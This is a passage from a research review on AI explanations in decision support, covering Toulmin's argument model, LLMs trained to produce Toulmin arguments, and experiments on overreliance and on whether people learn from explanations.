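Trust ratings also predict only roughly what people will do. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.425), but trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI advice on health-related questions, found only a weak correlation between stated trust and changes of opinion, and the correlation was weakest when the advice was most plausible.

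That study also tested obviously bad advice. Of the people who got it, 42% complained about its quality, yet between 40% and 78% moved towards it. Someone can recognise that advice is poor and still let it influence them, so experimenters have to measure people's decisions as well as their criticism of the advice.

More trust could even reduce checking. Warren and colleagues found that people who relied on the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who relied on its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, but if distrust leads people to check the evidence, they may check less when an explanation removes that distrust.

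### Which parts could help people check

The experiments on auditors, students and shoppers examined the parts of Toulmin's model that support a claim. None isolated the effect of a qualifier or a rebuttal, which limit the claim. The case for the model as a safeguard therefore depends on other experiments that tested similar information.

| Part | How it could expose an error | How it could mislead |
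|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The user knows that a fact is wrong | True facts make a wrong conclusion look well supported |
| Warrant | The user knows that the rule is wrong or doesn't apply | A sound general rule hides an exception |
| Backing | The user finds that the source doesn't support the rule | The user sees a source and doesn't read it |
| Qualifier | A low figure prompts the user to look again | A high figure accompanies a wrong answer |
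| Rebuttal | The user recognises the exception | A long standard list teaches users to ignore it |

**Rebuttals** seem the most promising. The message about unusual features that helped people in the apartment experiments worked much like a rebuttal, because it pointed to a reason the usual calculation might fail. Rebuttals should help most when they concern something the user can find out and the system can't. If the system already has a record of the seizure, it should account for that before sending the alert.

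Stating exceptions also has drawbacks. In the invented hospital, a doctor who dismissed every alert after a seizure would avoid 20 false alarms but miss two patients with sepsis. A system that mentions exceptions may also seem more candid, so people could trust it more without checking whether an exception applies.

**Qualifiers** can help if they vary with the case and usually express low confidence when the AI is wrong, as Behzad and colleagues' results with confidence scores showed. If every answer included a word such as "presumably", users couldn't tell from it which answers were less certain. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites an experiment in which language expressing uncertainty changed how much people relied on an LLM.

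Warrants can help people who know the subject. Other people may not know the exceptions to a sound rule, as when GPT-4V explained a harmless but asymmetric mole as a melanoma. Stating the warrant still shows what would have to be true for the grounds to support the claim. Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines suggests that people sometimes notice when the grounds don't support it.

**Backing** probably does more to persuade people than to help them decide, at least during a single decision. A doctor responding to an alert won't read a validation study, and most of Kim and Benbasat's shoppers skipped most of the backing available to them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak. Backing is more useful to people deciding whether to buy or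 approve a system, since they have time to read it and can ask for the data.

Grounds let users correct factual mistakes, such as a count of five missed payments when there were two. They don't help when the facts are right but the conclusion is wrong, which is usually the case in a false alarm.

Separating the parts also helps people say what they object to. A rejected borrower might accept that the lender has the right postcode but deny that postcode is a fair reason to refuse a loan. That is an objection to the warrant, so correcting the borrower's records would not answer it. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue similarly for explanations based on formal models of argument, because legal conclusions have exceptions and people can contest them. They say the remaining work includes testing such explanations in courts.

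Nobody needs a new theory to test whether these parts protect users. Researchers could show doctors the same alerts, some right and some wrong, and randomly assign each doctor to one of four versions:

- the alert alone
- the alert with its grounds
- the alert with grounds, warrant and backing
- the alert with all six parts

If Toulmin's structure merely persuades, adding the warrant and backing would make doctors agree more with both right and wrong alerts. If the qualifier and rebuttal help doctors check alerts, those who see all six parts would reject more false alarms than those who see only the supporting parts, without missing many more cases of sepsis. Some but not all of the wrong alerts should involve exceptions that the doctor could discover, because a rebuttal can help only with an exception that it mentions or brings to mind.

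### LLMs that write Toulmin arguments

Expert-system developers had to write each warrant by hand, but an LLM can produce all six parts of Toulmin's structure in seconds. So designers can now put any advice, right or wrong, in this form.

In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to diagnose patients this way in three stages. The models first learned to extract the facts of a case and list possible diagnoses, then to justify the leading diagnosis and argue against the alternatives, and finally to reach a conclusion and state how uncertain it was. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, generated the training examples, and an automatic scoring system selected the best.

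The researchers tested the results on 897 published cases. LLM judges scored each argument's grounds, warrant, backing, rebuttal and qualifier, and scored the diagnosis separately. The table gives scores out of 100 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training method | Argument quality | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 60.8 | 32.1 |
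| Toulmin arguments, in three stages | 72.8 | 32.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.1 | 32.8 |

Toulmin training improved the model's arguments by 12 points but its diagnoses by only half a point. Most of the diagnoses were still poor, so some of the improved arguments almost certainly supported wrong ones. A doctor using the trained model would see about as many mistakes as before, but they would be better argued.

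Zhan and colleagues' "TrustScore" measures the quality of arguments rather than anybody's trust in them. Clinicians also rated the arguments in 50 cases without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the Toulmin arguments 71.0, compared with 54.5 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 61.0 for reinforcement learning. So the clinicians also thought the Toulmin arguments were better, but they made no decisions with them, and the study doesn't show that the arguments would improve their decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the system in clinical work and that a model can still reach the right diagnosis through flawed reasoning.

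The training also changed the rebuttal, the part of Toulmin's structure best suited to exposing mistakes. Toulmin meant a circumstance that would defeat the claim, whereas the model was trained to list other diagnoses with brief reasons for rejecting them. Naming the alternatives could still prompt a doctor to consider one, but arguing against each of them gives the doctor more reasons to accept the model's answer.

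Some researchers use Toulmin's model to help another program instead of a person. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) had an LLM break cybersecurity standards into Toulmin's parts, which improved the results of a classification task on 396 examples. The researchers did not check the parts against human annotations, so the improvement doesn't show that the LLM identified them correctly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) had GPT-4o use the six parts to score how logically other models' recommendations followed from their reasoning.

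Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose recording the claim, evidence, warrant, tests and verdict before an AI agent saves a memory or goes ahead with a plan. The record would let someone find out later which step failed. They leave evaluation of the design to future work.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using Toulmin's model as a tool for checking. Its system extracts claims, grounds, warrants and other parts from a set of documents and displays them as a diagram that the user can edit. The LLM can suggest additions, but nothing enters the user's argument until the user accepts it. Users can also set a piece of evidence aside to see how much of the case depends on it.

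In one of their scenarios, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from four studies of mice. In a trial with patients, tumours responded in 27.7% of those given the new drug with an existing treatment and 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depends on the assumption that results in these mice will carry over to people, a warrant that none of the six papers states. Once the diagram shows that step, the researcher limits the claim to mice.

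The scenario shows well why an unstated warrant matters, because an attribution or a count of sources would have made the original claim look strong. But Vink and colleagues constructed the scenario themselves, so it is not evidence that the system improves people's conclusions. They also collected feedback from four professionals in consulting, product development, law and immunology, but did not measure whether the system made the professionals' judgements more accurate.

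Those professionals distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from how much it should be believed, which depends on who produced it, how recent it is and whether it applies to the case. Toulmin's diagram does not capture this distinction, so a lactate result from the wrong patient would fit under "grounds" as well as one from the right patient.

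## Whether people learn from AI explanations

Besides Toulmin's model, early researchers drew on cognitive learning theory, which concerns what people learn from an explanation. If a year of explanations taught a loan officer which signs of default matter, the officer would make better decisions alone and be more likely to notice when the system was wrong. An officer who learned only to click "accept" might lose the skill to do either.

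### How facts become skill

The American psychologist John Anderson developed one of the main theories, ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought), from the 1970s. It distinguishes facts that people can state from skills they can use. A new loan officer may know that large loans are riskier for people on low incomes. To apply this fact, the officer must recall it, find the applicant's income, work out the instalments and compare the two. With practice, these steps merge into a rule that the officer applies almost without thinking: if the instalments would take a large share of income, look for savings or other debts. An explanation can supply the fact, but according to Anderson, people turn facts into skills by using them to solve problems.

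People can also keep only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. The educational psychologist John Sweller built cognitive load theory on this limit in the 1980s. Some of the effort of learning comes from the subject itself, and some comes from poor presentation, such as having to match the bars on a chart to a table on another screen. The effort caused by poor presentation leaves people less capacity for learning. Experts see familiar patterns where novices see separate details, so an explanation that helps a novice may only slow an expert down.

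People often learn more when they explain something themselves. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 school students to explain each line of a text about blood circulation. These students learned more than ten others who read the text twice. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) cites other work in which people learned more from producing explanations than from receiving them. Users may therefore learn less when an AI system gives them a finished explanation than when they work one out themselves.

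### Explanations before and after the advice

Designers of expert systems took it for granted that users needed explanations, but had no theory of why anyone would use them. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed that people use them to learn, and divided explanations into two kinds. Feedforward explanations come before the system's conclusion and teach people about the task in general, such as which information matters and how to obtain it. Feedback explanations come after the conclusion and teach people how the system handled this particular case. Either kind can explain why, how or with what strategy, as in these invented examples:

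| | Feedforward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Why | "Missed payments matter because people who miss one often miss more" | "This result matters because the bank would lose most of the loan in a default" |
| How | "Count every payment in the credit report that was over 30 days late" | "The two missed payments took the score below the limit for a loan of this size" |
| Strategy | "Check whether the applicant can afford the loan, then whether they pay on time" | "The applicant passed the income check but failed the payment check" |

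On this theory, novices should want feedforward explanations because they lack general knowledge of the task. Experts already have that knowledge, so they should be more interested in comparing their reasoning about the case with the system's.

Arnold and colleagues (2006) broadly confirmed this in an experiment with insolvency professionals, in which 64 partners and managers and 82 less senior staff used a working expert system. The less senior staff used feedforward explanations more than the partners and managers, who mainly used feedback explanations. The more feedback explanations the partners and managers used, the more closely they followed the system's recommendations. As with the auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment, closer agreement doesn't show that they had learned anything.

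Mao and Benbasat (2000) studied what makes people ask for an explanation. They recorded novices and experienced professionals thinking aloud as they used an expert system for financial analysis. People asked for explanations when something in the output looked odd and they had trouble understanding it. The two groups differed in how much they used explanations and how they used them.

This is a problem for teaching novices. A novice who doesn't know what a normal result looks like may not notice a wrong one, and so may never open the explanation that would have taught them the most.

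### Taking the AI away

To find out whether people have learned from an AI, researchers have to test them without it. In the usual design, people solve some problems alone, practise on others with the AI, and then solve new ones alone. Researchers compare their improvement with that of people who practised in another way.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments of this type. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up three times: in the pretest, in practice and in the final test. The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

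improvement = (later score − pretest score) ÷ (1 − pretest score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. If someone got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the pretest score instead. All three experiments also included questions that people answered without AI help and then learned whether they were right, sometimes with an explanation.

| Help with the practice question | Improvement in practice | Improvement in the final test |
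|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI's explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, told afterwards whether they were right | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI, told afterwards whether they were right and why | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

Every form of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But when the AI recommended a meal and explained why, people learned no more than if they had only been told "Correct" or "Not quite". When it gave the same kind of explanation without recommending a meal, they learned about as much as people who got an explanation after answering. Gajos and Mamykina think people with a recommendation could simply follow it, whereas people without one had to work out which meal the explanation supported.

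Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help people learn, although this form of cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance in other studies. People who answered first learned far less than people who got feedback with reasons, even though both groups saw much the same explanations after answering. One difference is that people who got feedback found out whether they were right, while the others found out only what the AI would choose. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to a correction than to optional advice.

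Explanations with and without a recommendation were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is indirect. Most participants in the first experiment were volunteers, while most of those who saw explanations alone were paid online workers. However, a replication of the explanation-only experiment used only volunteers and reached the same conclusions, so recruitment probably doesn't account for the difference.

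A more important limitation is that the AI was always right. With only two meals to choose from, an explanation such as "avocados are a significant source of fat" also nearly gives the answer. The experiments therefore don't show what people learn when an explanation points to the wrong choice. The test came within minutes of the practice, so the experiments also don't show how long the learning lasts.

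People who enjoy effortful thinking improved more after seeing explanations alone, by 0.39 compared with 0.26 for everyone else. The two groups learned about equally from feedback with an explanation.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Withholding the recommendation may be impractical in a busy hospital or bank. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the recommendation but made the explanation contrastive. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one option over the one the person had in mind, which they argue is usually what people want to know when they ask "why this option?"

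In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle, builds strength, improves flexibility and takes place indoors in groups. The contrastive version says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. This version leaves out the points on which the two exercises are equal.

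The researchers predicted the likely mistake with a model trained on choices other people had made without AI. Some participants instead saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise, and others answered first and then saw a comparison with their own answer. Everyone made 14 practice decisions and took a five-decision test before and after them. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 practice decisions.

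| Practice condition | Right in the final test, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's recommendation with a likely mistake learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and were about as accurate during practice (56% and 58%). The gain in learning was about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. This result shows that people can learn even when they are given a recommendation.

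The evidence that the benefit came from anticipating the mistake is weaker. The difference between using likely mistakes and using random exercises was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and contrasting the AI's answer with the person's actual choice was not clearly better than an ordinary explanation. The comparison with no AI is also too favourable to the AI, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI. No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from recommendations alone.

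Contrastive explanations also did not reduce overreliance. They had little chance to do so in this study, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative exercise in the explanation was also wrong. A doctor might benefit more if the rejected alternative were sometimes the right diagnosis.

People could not tell how much they were learning. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they improved, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less.

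### Format and mental effort

People may have trouble remembering an explanation that they could easily follow on the screen. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from weights for each attribute, others from a tree of if-then rules, and others from both. Weights worked better for wine, where each attribute pushed the result steadily in one direction. Rules worked better for mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. But people predicted the AI's answers less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, while their accuracy with weights did not drop in this way.

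This was a proxy task because people predicted the AI's answer rather than whether a mushroom was edible. The result still matters for training, because an officer who can follow a decision tree while it is on screen may be unable to apply it a week later.

Herm (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities*, found that the type of explanation affected people's mental effort during the task, which was related to how well and how fast they worked. Explanations of individual cases did best. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations but reported less mental effort with them when the AI was right.

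People who simply accept a recommendation make very little effort, and the nutrition experiments suggest that they also learn very little, so low effort is not a good goal by itself. Cognitive load theory supports removing the effort of decoding a chart, but not the effort of working out what the facts imply. Contrastive explanations may do this by leaving out irrelevant points while still giving people two options to compare. In the exercise experiment, people in all five groups found the task about equally demanding.

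### What remains after weeks or months

Research on schoolwork gives some idea of the longer-term effects. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than those who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Similarly, people learned from nutrition explanations only when the AI didn't recommend a meal.

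*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports similar harm in experiments on fractions. Losing a familiar tool might itself disrupt people, so in one experiment the researchers also gave the comparison group a sidebar, which showed solutions participants had already seen. They removed both groups' sidebars before the final test.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics questions that AI could easily answer with those it could not, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In supervised tests, students' retention fell on the questions AI could answer, relative to the others. In unsupervised tests, it appeared to rise, with the odds of a correct answer increasing by 85% over the period, most likely because students used AI during the tests. The study did not assign students to use AI, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment,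 but few other explanations would account for opposite trends in the two kinds of test.

The students in these studies were mainly trying to learn, and none of the studies isolates the effect of explanations. Chatbots usually show their working when they solve an equation, so many of these students probably got explanations as well as answers, and if they did, the explanations did not prevent the harm.

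A study closer to decision support followed people for four weeks as they judged whether claims were true. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, Rani and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but that their accuracy on new claims without it fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or because people became bored.

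*Verification Learning Theory* proposes a stricter test, in which people judge new claims on unfamiliar topics months later. People who read that a particular diet study is unreliable learn one fact, but if the explanation prompts them to ask whether the study's participants resemble the people in the claim, they learn a check they can use on any topic. The paper's predictions come from a formal model, and researchers have yet to test whether people carry such checks from one field to another.

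### Learning to overweight one reason

What people learn from explanations can also make their decisions worse. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people decided whether to invest with real borrowers from an earlier study. Investors would double their money if the borrower repaid and lose it if not. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, made 20 with an AI's predictions, then repeated the first ten alone. During the middle stage, one group also saw LIME explanations, which showed how much each trait had counted toward the AI's prediction. Nobody learned the outcomes of their decisions until the end.

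| Share of decisions that were right | Before | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations showed that competitiveness counted against a borrower. Many participants already suspected this and began to give competitiveness too much weight. When the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness and the other nine traits, so people who marked the borrower down for being competitive were in effect counting it twice.

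People gave too much weight to one trait the AI had cited as a reason, and they rejected good advice. They continued to overweight that trait after the AI was gone. Critics of persuasive explanations would expect the opposite, that people would follow the AI more.

Participants also learned selectively. At first, they gave most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They relied on it less while they could see the explanations, but went back to their original weighting afterwards. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and discount evidence that doesn't.

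Their second study found the same tendency among 153 German property professionals, who estimated apartment prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. Beliefs about what affects prices changed by an average of €299 per square metre among those who saw SHAP explanations, compared with €165 among those who saw only the AI's predictions. The professionals moved their beliefs closer to an explanation when they already agreed with it about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. This bias was clearest where they were most confident.

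The professionals then carried what they had learned into a different market. The explanations had shown that apartments in districts with many Green voters cost about €650 more per square metre, and those in districts with few cost about €610 less. Everyone next priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, without any help:

| Average estimate per square metre | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
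|---|---|---|
| District with few Green voters | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| District with many Green voters | €4,600 | €6,092 |

These gaps are much larger than the effect shown for Frankfurt and Cologne. Each average comes from a small group, and the result for districts with many Green voters is only weakly significant, so the true effect may be smaller. The Chemnitz estimates were no less accurate overall. Still, an accurate explanation of a model in one city can teach people a rule that they then apply in places where nobody has checked whether it holds.

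### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Participants in the investment game might have corrected their mistakes if they had seen the results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians that chance in two experiments. The AI advice came without explanations, so the experiments tested whether experience corrects wrong advice, not whether explanations do.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

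The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. The drug helped both groups equally, so the physicians should have treated everyone. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which meant between six and seven fewer recoveries.

Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. They gave it 69.5 for highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The researchers count 50 as correct because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. By that standard, the physicians overrated the drug for highly sensitive patients and were about right for the others. Some may instead have reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%. Either way, the two ratings should have been the same.

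The labels affected which outcomes the physicians saw. On average, the physicians left untreated only about three of the patients labelled highly sensitive, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. They also saw about 19 treated patients recover in that group and 12 in the other, because they had treated more patients in the first group. Anyone who judged the drug by the number of recoveries would have thought the labels were right.

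In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for either group. The physicians again generally trusted the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

The physicians had no other information about the patients, so they had more reason to rely on the label than they would in a clinic. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they don't show how well physicians learn from outcomes when no AI has told them what to expect. An explanation might have helped by giving the physicians something to check, or it might have made the labels more convincing. A hospital could address the problem more directly by showing physicians the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients under each label, since a physician who sees one patient at a time has to remember all four rates.
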